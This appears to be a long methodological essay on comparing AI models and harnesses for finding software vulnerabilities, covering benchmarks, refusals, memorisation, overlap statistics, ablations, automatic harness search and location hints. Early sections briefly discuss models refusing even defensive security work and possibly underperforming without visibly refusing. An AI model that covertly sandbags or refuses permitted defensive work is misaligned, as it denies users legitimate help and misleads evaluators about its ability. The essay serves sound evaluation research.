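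Safeguards can lower a model's score without lowering its ability. *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026), which compares models in the web-hosting company Vercel's own harness, leaves out Anthropic's Fable 5 because it declines even defensive security work. Pedhapati and colleagues worry more about models that do less without visibly refusing, and they suggest this as one reason Opus 4.8 found fewer flaws than the older Sonnet 4.6. Their other guess is that its extra reasoning leads it to drop real findings. Opus 4.8 also did poorly on Vercel's benchmark, where it found 13 of 231 known flaws and GLM-5.2 found 19 or 20. This second poor result makes one unlucky run a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether safeguards or lower ability caused the low scores.

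The same problem affects Cloudflare's comparison. Its copy of Mythos Preview lacked the additional safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their generally available models, and those safeguards may explain some of the exploits that other models left unfinished. Mythos Preview still refused some requests, but inconsistently. It refused to examine one project, then complied after an unrelated change to the project's environment.

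Testers can record refusals separately from misses and repeat the refused tasks with the special access some developers give vetted security teams. Echo used such a programme to reach GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the vetted and public versions of one model on the same tasks would also reveal drops in performance that occur without a visible refusal. Someone choosing a tool should count a refusal as a miss, because it leaves the flaw unfound, but someone estimating what the model could do without safeguards should not.

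Reasoning effort can change which model comes first. In DeepsecBench, which reports the median of three runs, Claude Opus 5 found 57 of the 231 flaws at medium effort and GPT-5.6 Sol found 49. At the highest settings tested, Sol found 71 and Opus 5 found 65. More effort didn't help Grok 4.5, which found 32 flaws at medium and 30 at high. Effort labels may not match between developers, so it is safer to run each model at several settings and publish every result with its cost. Otherwise, the models may be compared on very different budgets, as in Echo's swap, where one model ran eight times as long as another.

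A model may also have seen a fix in training if the fix became public before the end of the model's training data. In an old test, this tends to favour the newest model. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs when they asked it to exploit some known Linux flaws. Hacktron avoided this problem by using only fixes that appeared after the stated training cutoff of every model.

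*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, describes a benchmark of nine flaws that its author also believes are recent enough. All nine came from Anthropic's list of flaws that Mythos had found, so Mythos gets a perfect score by construction, and the benchmark can measure only how far other models fall short.

Vercel keeps its test code secret instead. Ubl and Dodds add that a model reciting memorised fixes would find nearly everything, whereas the best result was 30.7%. That is evidence against wholesale memorisation, but a model could still have remembered a few fixes. Searching for zero-days largely avoids the problem, although nobody then knows how many flaws there are to find.

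One run per model can be enough when there are many targets. Much of the luck averages out over Anthropic's 7,000 entry points, so the increase in crashes is convincing. Echo tested only three packages and Hacktron one application, and neither reports repeated runs. The security consultancy TrustedSec gave each model 100 attempts at each of eight challenges, because pass rates of 10% and 30% differ by only two passes in ten attempts.

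Nearly all of these testers also have a commercial interest in the result. Hacktron sells the harness that it says beat ordinary coding agents, and its website announces a partnership with OpenAI, whose model ranked first. Anthropic compared its new model with its old ones. Vercel sells access to many models and advises customers to use several. Snyk (2026) sells a code scanner and scored Claude models by their agreement with it. As Snyk points out, this gives the scanner a score of 100% by definition.

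This is a reason to prefer tests that an outsider can check, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Hacktron lists the 15 patches, so a competitor could repeat its test. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, then gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's outside developers, who verified them.

### Which flaws each model finds

Two models that each find 20 flaws may have found the same 20 flaws, or 40 different ones between them. Even the totals depend on how each model divides up what it finds. In *AI Experiment Notes*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, three models each ran once on the same code and reported 15, 13 and 13 findings. The first model's total was higher partly because it listed similar problems separately for each place where they occurred.

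A fair count therefore starts by grouping reports that share a root cause, meaning that a single fix would remove them all. The tester can then make a table with a row for each root cause and a column for each run. The overlap of two models is the number of flaws that both found, and the union is the number that at least one of them found. Dividing the overlap by the union gives the Jaccard index, which is 0 when the models share no findings and 1 when their lists are identical. A model's unique findings are those that no other model in the test produced.

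A table of this kind published by Hacktron shows why a model with a lower total may be the better one to add. Of the seven serious flaws, Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 both missed one, the account takeover that only GPT-5.5 and Gemini found. A team already using Sonnet would find no additional serious flaws by adding DeepSeek. Adding Gemini would let it find all seven, although Gemini found fewer flaws than Sonnet overall.

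The fair comparison for the union of three models' findings is the union of three runs of the best single model. Three models together can't find less than the best of them, but any gain could come from the extra runs rather than from combining different models. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws, and that pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most models.

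The number of unique findings depends on which other models are in the test. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares 24 configurations, each run twice in one harness. Together they found 265 confirmed root causes. The best configuration, which used GLM-5.3, found 160 of them. Only 38 of the 265 (14%) were found by only one model. Echo's share of unique findings was 83%, but each of its models was compared with only two others.

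Uneven coverage can also make agreement between models look rarer than it is. SRLabs, a security consultancy, tested four models on two codebases and found that all four reported only two of 53 vulnerability categories. But one of the models had searched only one of the codebases, so it could not have found categories that appeared only in the other.

### Different abilities or random search

Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, concludes from the small overlap that asking which model is best is "the wrong question". He warns that a defender who relies on one model might miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another. The defender needs a second model if the models have different abilities, but running the first model again might work just as well if each run is largely a random search.

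Three identical models could have produced Echo's result. Suppose the packages contain 288 issues and every run finds each issue with a probability of 1/6, independently of the other runs. Three runs would then give, on average:

found by one run only: 288 × 3 × 1/6 × (5/6)² = 100

found by two runs: 288 × 3 × (1/6)² × 5/6 = 20

found by all three: 288 × (1/6)³ = 1.3

Echo's counts were 100, 20 and 1. The first two determine the values 288 and 1/6, so only the third tests the idea, and the close match doesn't show that the models are alike. But it means Echo's overlap figures alone can't distinguish different abilities from random search.

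Repeated runs in another study suggest a real difference between models. Echo's Jaccard index, pooled over the three pairs of models, is about 0.09. If the models were identical random searchers, two runs of the same model would agree no more than that, but in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, two runs of the same model had an index between 0.35 and 0.83. Those figures cover confirmed flaws, though, while most of Echo's issues are untested candidates, which probably vary more from run to run.

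*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) measured that variation by scanning ten small JavaScript applications five times with each of five Claude configurations. All five runs produced 134 of the 158 findings that matched Snyk's own scanner, but 80 of the 161 unmatched findings appeared in only one run. Even so, Snyk's full counts imply an average index of about 0.37 between two identical runs for the unmatched findings, four times Echo's figure. But the most realistic application had only about 380 lines of JavaScript, while one of Echo's libraries had more than 80,000 lines of code. A model has many more places to look in a large library, so two identical runs might agree less there.

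Echo's results for individual packages are also weak evidence of a real difference between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol produced six of the seven validated findings on one Java library and two on the other packages. Such a concentration would rarely occur by chance if the findings were independent, but they may not be, because one good lead can produce several findings in a single run.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the models judge flaws rather than which flaws they find. GLM-5.3 rated one flaw critical, Mythos 5.1 rated it high, and Sol treated it as documented behaviour. Testing found its severity was low. Sol had evidently noticed it too, so an overlap count that leaves out dismissed candidates can make the models' searches look more different than they were.

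To decide the question, Echo would need to run each model several times on Echo's own packages with unchanged settings, test every candidate, and compare the overlap between runs of one model with the overlap between runs of different models. If both overlaps stayed near 0.09, the differences between the models' lists would be mostly luck. If two runs of Mythos 5.1 had an index of 0.4 while Mythos 5.1 and GLM-5.3 stayed near 0.09, the models would be finding different things for reasons other than luck.

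Showing that one model can't find a flaw that another can would take many more runs. If each run has a one-in-six chance of finding a flaw, there is a 40% chance that five runs will all miss it. Bringing that below 5% takes 17 runs, which would cost about $5,000 for Mythos 5.1 at Echo's prices.

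## Changing or removing parts of the harness

Testers can also keep the same model and change the harness. Google's Project Naptime (2024), which later became Big Sleep, was an early example of a richer harness. Benchmarks of the time, such as CyberSecEval 2, tested whether a model could identify the flaw in a short, self-contained test case. Google's researchers connected a leading model to a code browser, a sandbox and a debugger so that it could move through a large program, run it and inspect what happened. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) classes this as an advance in architecture, since the model's job became planning which tool to use next. The system later found previously unknown memory flaws in widely used software. Those finds show that the system works as a whole, but not how much the debugger contributed or whether the code browser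 alone would have been enough.

### Adding, removing and replacing

To measure what one part contributes, a tester can add it to a minimal harness or remove it from a full one. Researchers call the removal test an ablation. A tester can also exchange the whole harness for another, which measures all the differences between the two at once. If f(P) is the average number of confirmed findings with the set of parts P, and N is the full set, these designs estimate:

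gain from adding part i = f(i alone) − f(no parts)

loss from removing part i = f(N) − f(N without i)

difference from replacing the harness = f(N) − f(the other harness)

The same part can look valuable in one design and useless in another, as in this invented example.

| Invented data: bugs found | Minimal harness | First part only | Second part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that back each other up | 4 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
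| Parts that depend on each other | 4 | 5 | 5 | 22 |

In the top row, the parts might be a fuzzer and a set of search patterns that mostly catch the same bugs. Adding either one to the minimal harness finds 16 more bugs, but removing either from the full harness loses only 2, because the remaining part still finds 16. A team that relied on the removal tests might drop both and lose 18. In the bottom row, the parts might be a compiler and a memory-error detector that works only on compiled programs. Adding either one alone finds 1 more bug, while removing either loses 17. Those losses add up to 34, but the two parts together contribute only 18. Replacing the minimal harness with the full one finds 18 more bugs in both rows.

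A removal test can also exaggerate a part's importance, because the designers built the rest of the harness around it. If the prompts still include an instruction to use the removed debugger, some of the loss comes from that confusing instruction. The loss also depends on the model. In SWE-Test, the strongest model hardly needed the checking tool. The problem with addition tests is that the tester has to choose some tools for the starting point, because a model with no harness can't open a file.

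Replacing the whole harness is the natural test for someone choosing between finished products. *ChainAgent* (2026) compares the ChainAgent harness, which was designed for PHP web applications, with OpenAI's Codex. When both ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, ChainAgent found 136 real vulnerabilities and Codex found 58. With Qwen 3.8 Flash, ChainAgent found 132 and the gap was smaller, so how much the harness mattered depended on the model. The comparison doesn't show which part of ChainAgent produced the 78 additional findings with DeepSeek.

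Replacing a single stage gives a more specific answer. The *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), a digest of new research, describes AnyPoC, a system that tries to write a test that triggers a suspected bug. AnyPoC's developers compared it with Claude Code and Codex on bug reports from the same source, so the difference in results comes from the checking stage. AnyPoC produced 1.3 times as many valid tests for real bugs and rejected 9.8 times as many false reports. The second ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many false reports the other agents accepted.

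### A very small model and nine planted flaws

Riegler and colleagues removed several parts of the harness at once. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines, with nine planted flaws of different types and some harmless code that looks dangerous. Seven agents worked through three rounds, all using LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a model with 1.2 billion parameters that is small enough to run on a laptop.

The full pipeline first examines the source code. Hand-written patterns flag suspicious lines, the agents cite lines they consider faulty, and a script corrects the labels for the type of flaw. A fuzzer then runs the program under AddressSanitizer, starting from test inputs the researchers wrote by hand and adding variations the model generated. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

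For the comparison, Riegler and colleagues disabled the hand-written inputs, the patterns and the label correction, and counted only what the model produced. None of the model's test inputs triggered a crash, so by that standard it found 0 of 9. Some inputs contained a constant's name instead of its value, and others contained placeholder text. The model also cited six lines as faulty. Two matched planted flaws, and it named the right type for one.

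Fuzzing found seven of the nine flaws, and scripted searches of the source code found the other two, an integer overflow and a hard-coded password. The model received credit for one finding, the password, which a scripted search had also found.

The most informative test missing from the paper is a run of the full pipeline without the model. The breakdown suggests that this run would still find all or nearly all of the nine flaws, although the fuzzer did use some variations from the model. If so, removing the model would make almost no difference, whereas removing the handcrafted parts means finding nine fewer flaws when counted by crash, or seven fewer when counted by cited line. Conventional security tools probably found the flaws with very little contribution from the model, so the result doesn't show that a good harness made a tiny model capable of finding vulnerabilities.

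Riegler and colleagues admit that they tuned the pipeline on these nine flaws. They developed it through five versions against the same program, and they call the pipeline's score of 9 of 9 close to a fixed point of its own design. To find the last flaw, the integer overflow, they had to add a search for the kind of arithmetic that causes it. An earlier version scored 100% by reading the names of the flaws in the program's comments. After they fixed this, a run with five agents found eight flaws.

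They argue that the difference between 9 and 0 is what matters, and that tuning the harness can't make the unaided model find the bugs. This is a convincing defence of the 0, but tuning did help produce the 9. On a new program, the same pipeline might find four flaws and the model alone none, so the harness would contribute four. The experiment shows that the handcrafted parts mattered greatly on this program, but not how large their effect would be on others.

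The lower figure is also uncertain, because Riegler and colleagues report that the same configuration can correctly cite from none to four of the planted flaws in different runs. They also didn't test a larger model. They use the experiment to argue that regulators should assess whole systems, but they explicitly don't claim that systems matter more than models.

### Agents working with a fuzzer

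Larger models contribute much more in Gondar, Team Atlanta's system for finding flaws in Java programs. The team, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, describes in *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* how Gondar combines three agents with Jazzer, a Java fuzzer.

Gondar starts from sinks, calls where a flaw can do damage, such as a call that runs an operating-system command. A code-analysis tool lists thousands of sinks, and filters, including the first agent, cut the list to a few hundred. A second agent reads the code leading to each sink and writes inputs that should reach it. A third takes inputs that reach a sink and tries to modify them to trigger the flaw. Jazzer runs at the same time and exchanges inputs with the agents.

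Team Atlanta tested 15 configurations on 54 flaws in 22 open-source projects. Seven configurations used Gondar with different models, three were ablations, and five were baselines. A flaw counts as exploited when an input sets off Jazzer's detectors, which is close to a confirmed finding in other studies.

| Configuration | Flaws exploited, of 54 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer alone, 3 cores for 12 hours | 8 | not stated |
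| Jazzer alone, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 |
| Gondar without its exploitation agent | 18 | not stated |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 |
| Gondar with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 to 41 | about $2,400 to $3,100 |

Removing Gondar's exploitation agent reduced the number of flaws it exploited from 37 to 18. Removing its exploration agent reduced the number of flaws it reached from 42 to 29, the same number that Jazzer reached on 50 cores with no agents. The two losses can't be ranked because one counts flaws exploited and the other counts flaws reached.

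The agents and the fuzzer depended on each other for seven of the 54 flaws, which neither found alone. For one flaw in Apache ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, an agent wrote archive files with nearly the right structure, and Jazzer altered them until one triggered the flaw. An addition test would credit neither part with these seven flaws, while removal tests would credit each part with all seven.

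The table also allows a rough comparison of model and harness. Within Gondar, replacing GPT-5-nano with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the seven models, raises the total by 14 flaws. Switching from Jazzer to Gondar with GPT-5-nano raises it by 19, but Jazzer doesn't use a language model, so that gain comes from the harness and GPT-5-nano together. To separate their contributions, Team Atlanta would have to run GPT-5-nano in an ordinary coding agent on the same 54 flaws.

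Of the 54 flaws, 20 came from the competition for which Team Atlanta designed Gondar, and the team inserted another 15 itself, following patterns from real vulnerabilities. A rival harness might do relatively better on other flaws. Gondar has also found four zero-days in real software, so its ability isn't limited to the benchmark, but there is no comparison with other harnesses for those finds.

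### Automatic redesign of the harness

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara and elsewhere built AgentFlow, which designs the harness automatically while the model stays the same. AgentFlow represents a harness as a small program that specifies the agents' roles, which agents pass results to which others, the prompts, the tools and the order of work. A language model proposes new versions, and a quick check discards the roughly one-fifth that have broken connections. AgentFlow then runs and scores the rest. The language model reads the records of what went wrong and proposes the next change.

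On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent carries out by typing computer commands, changes to the harness raised the pass rate from 35.2% to 84.3%, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model throughout. According to the *Daily Scholar Papers Report*, better basic infrastructure added 28.8 percentage points, specialised agents added 15.8, and combining several agents' attempts added 4.5.

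The developers also repeated the search while forbidding one kind of change at a time. The search reached 76.4% without changes to the structure, 71.9% without changes to the tools, and only 51.8% without changes to the prompts. Each restricted search produced a different harness, so these scores don't show how the best harness would perform with one part removed. Compared with the unrestricted search, the three losses add up to 52.8 points, while the total gain was 49.1. That difference is only about three tasks, so the three kinds of change seem to contribute almost independently.

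The 49-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 is a misleading measure of the harness's contribution because the starting harness was unusually weak. On Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard*, the same model scores 58.4% in Terminus 2, the general-purpose harness from the SWE-Test and Harbor studies. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, whose title mislabels a general benchmark as a vulnerability discovery one, lists other harnesses running models from the Claude Opus 4 line. AgentFlow's lead depends on which of these harnesses it is compared with.

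| Harness that AgentFlow replaces | Pass rate | AgentFlow's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow's own starting harness | 35.2% | 49.1 |
| Terminus 2, measured by Vals AI | 58.4% | 25.9 |
| Terminus 2, in Wizwand's snapshot | 65.6% | 18.7 |
| ForgeCode, the best competitor | 81.4% | 2.9 |

For someone already using ForgeCode, the automatic search solves perhaps three more tasks. Stronger models also seem to gain less from the harness on this benchmark. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1, GPT-5.5 rises from 78.2% in Terminus 2 to 83.4% in Codex, and Claude Fable 5 rises from 80.4% in Terminus 2 to 83.1% in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 87.6% in plain Terminus 2, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard*. The benchmark has been revised, so this score can't be compared exactly with AgentFlow's 84.3%, but switching to a newer model evidently provided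 most of the improvement that the elaborate harness had given the older one.

AgentFlow's developers then used it to search Google's Chrome browser, with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Here the system scored each harness by the number of distinct crashes it produced. The search found ten zero-days, all of which Google's bug-reward programme accepted. Two were critical flaws that could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. Riegler and colleagues add that the search ran on 192 graphics processors for seven days.

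This is strong evidence that Kimi K2.5 can find serious flaws in Chrome when it has a suitable harness and a lot of computing power. Measuring the harness's share would require a control in which Kimi K2.5 searched the same version of Chrome with the same computing power but a different harness. If Kimi K2.5 found one flaw in a plain harness, the search for a better harness would account for nine of the ten flaws. If it found eight, the search would account for only two. The developers didn't run such a control, although they could have used AgentFlow's starting harness for it. The benchmark gain doesn't measure the harness's share in Chrome either, because it comes from another model and from tasks that mostly don't involve finding vulnerabilities.

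### A harness fitted to its test

According to the digest, AgentFlow's search keeps the harness with the best pass rate on the benchmark tasks and then reports that same pass rate. This is a milder form of the problem with Riegler and colleagues' nine flaws. A search that tries many harnesses on the same tasks tends to keep some changes that help only with those tasks. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which most of the gain from such searches disappeared on new tasks.

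MetaVul also improves a harness automatically, but Ceka and colleagues tested the results on code and models not used in the search. Each test item pairs a vulnerable C or C++ function with its fixed version, and the system gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. The search used 202 pairs. The final test used 430 others from 141 open-source projects, after the researchers removed five that also appeared in the search set. They ran the search separately with four models.

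| Model used in the search | Gain on the 202 search pairs, in points | Gain on the 430 new pairs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 21.3 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.8 | 25.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.3 | 8.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.4 | 5.6 |

In three of the four runs, only about a third to a little over half of the gain carried over to new pairs. The two sets may differ in difficulty, which would account for some of the shrinkage and help explain why DeepSeek's gain grew. The results on new pairs may also be slightly overstated, because each search ended with one to five finalists that traded off different goals, and Ceka and colleagues report the best of them. Even so, all four searches produced a harness that beat the starting version on unfamiliar code.

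The harnesses also helped models that weren't used in the search, by 4.7 to 14.7 points. The largest of these gains came from giving Claude Opus 5 the harness developed with Opus 4.6. Opus 5 gained more from it than Opus 4.6 did on the same new pairs, so the harness hadn't merely compensated for the older model's weaknesses.

MetaVul's harness is narrow, however. It prepares one function for the model and interprets the reply. The model has no tools and can't see the rest of the program. The experiment therefore mostly measures the effect of better instructions, and it can't show whether a fuzzer or debugger would transfer as well.

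A new harness can also raise the score while causing the model to miss more real flaws. Ceka and colleagues transferred a harness developed with DeepSeek to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and tested it on the full set of 435 pairs. The number of pairs it got right, which is the main measure, rose from 74 to 103. Based on their error rates, false alarms fell from 234 to 144, but the number of vulnerable functions it flagged also fell, from 252 to 186, so it missed 66 more real flaws. A team with too few people to check reports might prefer the new harness, while a team that can test every candidate automatically would probably prefer the old one. GPT-4o is not a good detector with either harness, since tossing a coin for each function would get about 109 pairs right.

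### Unequal budgets

Adding a part to a harness often adds computation. Riegler and colleagues' pipeline found six flaws with three agents, eight with five and nine with seven, so more computation alone can look like a better design. An ablation can have the opposite problem. A system without its exploitation agent makes fewer calls to the model, and unless the tester reassigns those calls to the remaining parts, the result reflects the loss of both the agent and its calls.

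The best reply is to give the simpler system more resources and see whether it improves. Team Atlanta gave Jazzer about 17 times as many cores and twice the time. It reached three more flaws but exploited no more than before. For half the targets, the fuzzer took no more than 15 minutes to reach 95% of its final code coverage. More computing power evidently would not have closed Jazzer's gap with Gondar, at least on these programs. The test can't rule out that a plain agent making many more calls to a language model would have come closer.

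The final score also leaves out the model calls used to search for a harness automatically. MetaVul tests every candidate harness on 404 functions and allows up to 15 rounds, which can mean about 6,000 model calls before anyone puts the harness to use. This may be worthwhile if a company then uses the harness for years. It is harder to justify for a single vulnerability search, where the same calls could have gone towards looking for flaws.

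### Real flaws that the harness loses

A harness can also make results worse. Evron (2026) points out in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* that an empty report may mean that the code is safe, that the model examined a flaw and missed it, or that the harness lost the flaw before or after the model's analysis. The report usually looks the same in all three cases.

Evron examined 12 open-source harnesses, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Cisco and Visa, and identified 13 ways they can drop a real flaw. He calls a drop silent if the report and the other files a user is told to read neither name the missing item nor include a count of skipped items that can be tied to it. In one demonstration, six harnesses dropped the same vulnerable file before its code reached their model, and five gave no notice.

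Most of the causes are ordinary shortcuts. Several harnesses choose files by extension, so they never open program files without one. Another rule skips any path containing "log" to avoid log files, so it also skips login.py. Some harnesses stop after a fixed number of items. Vercel's deepsec can match a returning bug to an old record marked as fixed and then leave the bug out of the new report.

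Other drops happen after the model has found the flaw. The raptor harness downgrades any finding that no other analysis tool supports, which can remove a correct finding from its results. Evron confirmed this in six runs with GPT-6 Astra. Rivian's ai-sast accepts a finding only if the checking model's reply starts with "TRUE". A new model that reached the same conclusion but began its reply differently would appear to have found nothing. Swapping models in this harness would therefore partly measure how well each model follows the expected format.

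These losses change how much credit the model appears to deserve. Suppose a harness shows the model 80% of the vulnerable code and its later checks keep 75% of the real flaws the model reports. If these losses are unrelated to what the model can find, the final result is:

share of flaws reported = 0.80 × (share the model recognises) × 0.75

If the harness shows the model only 60% of the flaws, replacing a model that recognises 40% of the flaws it sees with one that recognises 80% would raise the final result from 24% to 48%, a gain of 24 points from a 40-point improvement in the model. Even a perfect model would score only 60%, and a tester who knew only the final score might wrongly conclude that the remaining flaws were too difficult for it.

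Evron does not say how common these drops are, so the size of the effect in published comparisons is unknown. Most of his examples come from reading the code. He looked most closely at raptor and OpenAnt, two harnesses he helps maintain, which may be why he found more problems in them.

Filtering is also often a reasonable choice. Team Atlanta reports that Gondar's filters reduce thousands of sinks to a few hundred while keeping over 96% of the exploitable ones. Without the filters, the agents would spend most of their time on harmless code. Team Atlanta could measure how many exploitable sinks were lost because it knew where the flaws were. Other testers can do the same with known or planted flaws by recording whether the vulnerable code reached the model, whether the model reported the flaw, and whether a later stage rejected it. They can then confirm the cause by changing it and running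 the analysis again. When Evron's OpenAnt harness ignored a vulnerable Python file with no extension, adding ".py" to the file's name brought it back into the analysis.

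## What changes when the model is told where to look

Some of the harnesses that Evron examined miss a flaw because the vulnerable code never reaches the model. A tester can instead inflate a result by giving the model exactly the right code. A location hint is advance information about which code to examine or what kind of flaw it contains. It can be as broad as a file name or as narrow as a single function with a suggestion to check its arithmetic.

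A system has to get through three steps, search, recognition and confirmation, to make a confirmed finding:

P(confirmed finding) = P(right code examined) × P(flaw recognised, given that code) × P(confirmed, given recognition)

Suppose systems A and B both recognise a flaw 90% of the time when they examine the right function, and both confirm 80% of the flaws they recognise. A examines the right function in 50% of its runs and B in 2%. A then finds and confirms the flaw in 36% of runs, and B in about 1.4%. If a tester gives both systems the function and asks what is wrong with it, both score 90%.

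A test that gives the model the vulnerable function measures only recognition. The tester has already done the search and knows the answer, so nobody needs to confirm it. Even the recognition score may be too high, because in a real search the model would see the function among other code, with no particular reason to suspect it.

### Eight models and one function

The dispute of April 2026 over Mythos Preview was largely about a test of this kind. The test came from AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and repairs vulnerabilities, and its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes it in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. One of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased was a 17-year-old bug in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. A function there copied data from a network message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that the data would fit.

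AISLE gave this function to eight small or cheap models and told them that it handles credentials from the network and that the length of the data comes from the incoming message. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight found the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

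The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is subtler because it combines three errors. The code fails to check where a range of network data begins, a comparison gives the wrong answer when two numbers are extremely far apart (wraparound), and the system can then write through an empty pointer and crash. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain, and AISLE graded the other models on how close they came. The table also includes a later test on the repaired FreeBSD function.

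| Model | Runs that called the repaired FreeBSD function safe | AISLE's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |

Fort calls this uneven pattern a jagged frontier. GPT-OSS-120b, which did best here, failed a third test in which a short, harmless program appears to contain a textbook database flaw, while GPT-OSS-20b passed it. He concludes that the lasting advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model. AISLE sells such a system and can run it with models from different companies, so the conclusion suits its business.

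Fort writes that the test doesn't show that open models can find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw on their own, and he calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The hints do make the task easier, but the models also had no tools. A model that can run the code might recognise flaws that it misses in a single reply, so a low grade in the table isn't an upper bound on what the same model could do in a good harness.

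Others drew stronger conclusions than AISLE did. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported the caveats under a headline that left them out. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, argues that public discussion often went far beyond AISLE's claims, since AISLE never asked a cheap model to search a large codebase.

### The repaired function

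After Fort published the results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran seven of its models on both versions. The models found the flaw in every run on the flawed function, but they also reported a flaw in 13 of the 19 runs on the repaired one. Five of the seven models raised a false alarm in most of their runs.

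GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 answered "vulnerable" every time, whichever version of the function they received, so the perfect score doesn't show that they could tell the versions apart. Under MetaVul's rule, which requires a correct answer on both versions, all three would score zero on this function.

That rule would be a little harsh, because the models did recognise the real flaw. On the flawed version, they identified the unchecked copy and worked out how much space remained. On the repaired version, they usually argued that the length could be negative and slip past the new check, which is impossible for the type of number FreeBSD uses. But somebody who didn't already know the answer would have received two confident reports and had no way to tell which was true.

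Fort takes this as support for his view, since a good system would filter out the bad reports. It shows that these models need a filter, but not that a cheap one can remove bad reports without also discarding real flaws. AISLE's next experiment partly addressed that question.

### From one function to the whole file

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested a weaker hint on the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model had eight attempts with the whole file and eight with the vulnerable function alone. The prompt amounted to "find the vulnerability in this file", which still reveals that there is one.

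When given the whole file, the models made 80 attempts across the two flaws. A model named the right function as its main finding and gave at least part of the explanation in only three attempts. In another 18, it mentioned the function but put a different problem first. Including those 18, 71 attempts led with a different problem, and Semgrep doesn't report whether any of those problems were real.

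Semgrep says that no model reliably found the correct primary finding, even when given only the function. This is fair for OpenBSD, where only three of 40 attempts gave all three parts of the flaw and concluded that the code was vulnerable. It is too harsh for FreeBSD, where Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each named the function and a mechanism in all eight attempts but never earned full marks. Full marks required mentioning a 400-byte limit or the resulting 304-byte overflow, and a different function enforces that limit, according to *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, Anthropic's disclosure record for the flaw. Semgrep's results for DeepSeek are also unclear, because Semgrep reports five misses on the FreeBSD function in its text but lists several of the same attempts as having found it in its table.

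The OpenBSD results show how much a short hint can reveal. Judging by Semgrep's abbreviations, its models identified the missing check in 32 of the 40 function-level attempts and the empty pointer in 29, but the wraparound in only four. Fort gives "consider wraparound behavior" as an example of the hints in AISLE's prompts. AISLE had evidently pointed its models towards the part that Semgrep's models usually missed, yet most of AISLE's models still failed to put the whole chain together.

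Semgrep goes further and claims that AISLE told the models how the flaw works. That is nearly true for OpenBSD, but it overstates the help Fort describes for FreeBSD, where AISLE told the models where the data came from and left them to notice the missing check.

In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security, another company that sells AI security tools, took an intermediate approach. It named the right file, then had the model under test divide that file into chunks. A separate agent examined each chunk and could read the rest of the repository. The FreeBSD file produced 42 chunks. Semgrep and Vidoc tested two of the same models, so the table shows their results side by side. For Semgrep, it counts attempts that put the right function first and gave a mechanism (FreeBSD) or at least two of the three errors (OpenBSD). For Vidoc, it counts runs that reached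 the same root cause.

| What the model received | Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | GPT-5.4, OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| File in chunks, one agent each (Vidoc) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Vulnerable function alone (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 went from no successes to three out of three on both flaws without a narrower hint from the testers. The harness turned a hint about the file into a series of hints about functions, one of which was right. But the agent given the right chunk was one of 42, and the other 41 may have reported problems elsewhere. Vidoc doesn't say how many false reports they made. Among the other flaws Vidoc tested from Anthropic's list, both models found a certificate flaw in the Botan library in every run, but neither fully reproduced the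 flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

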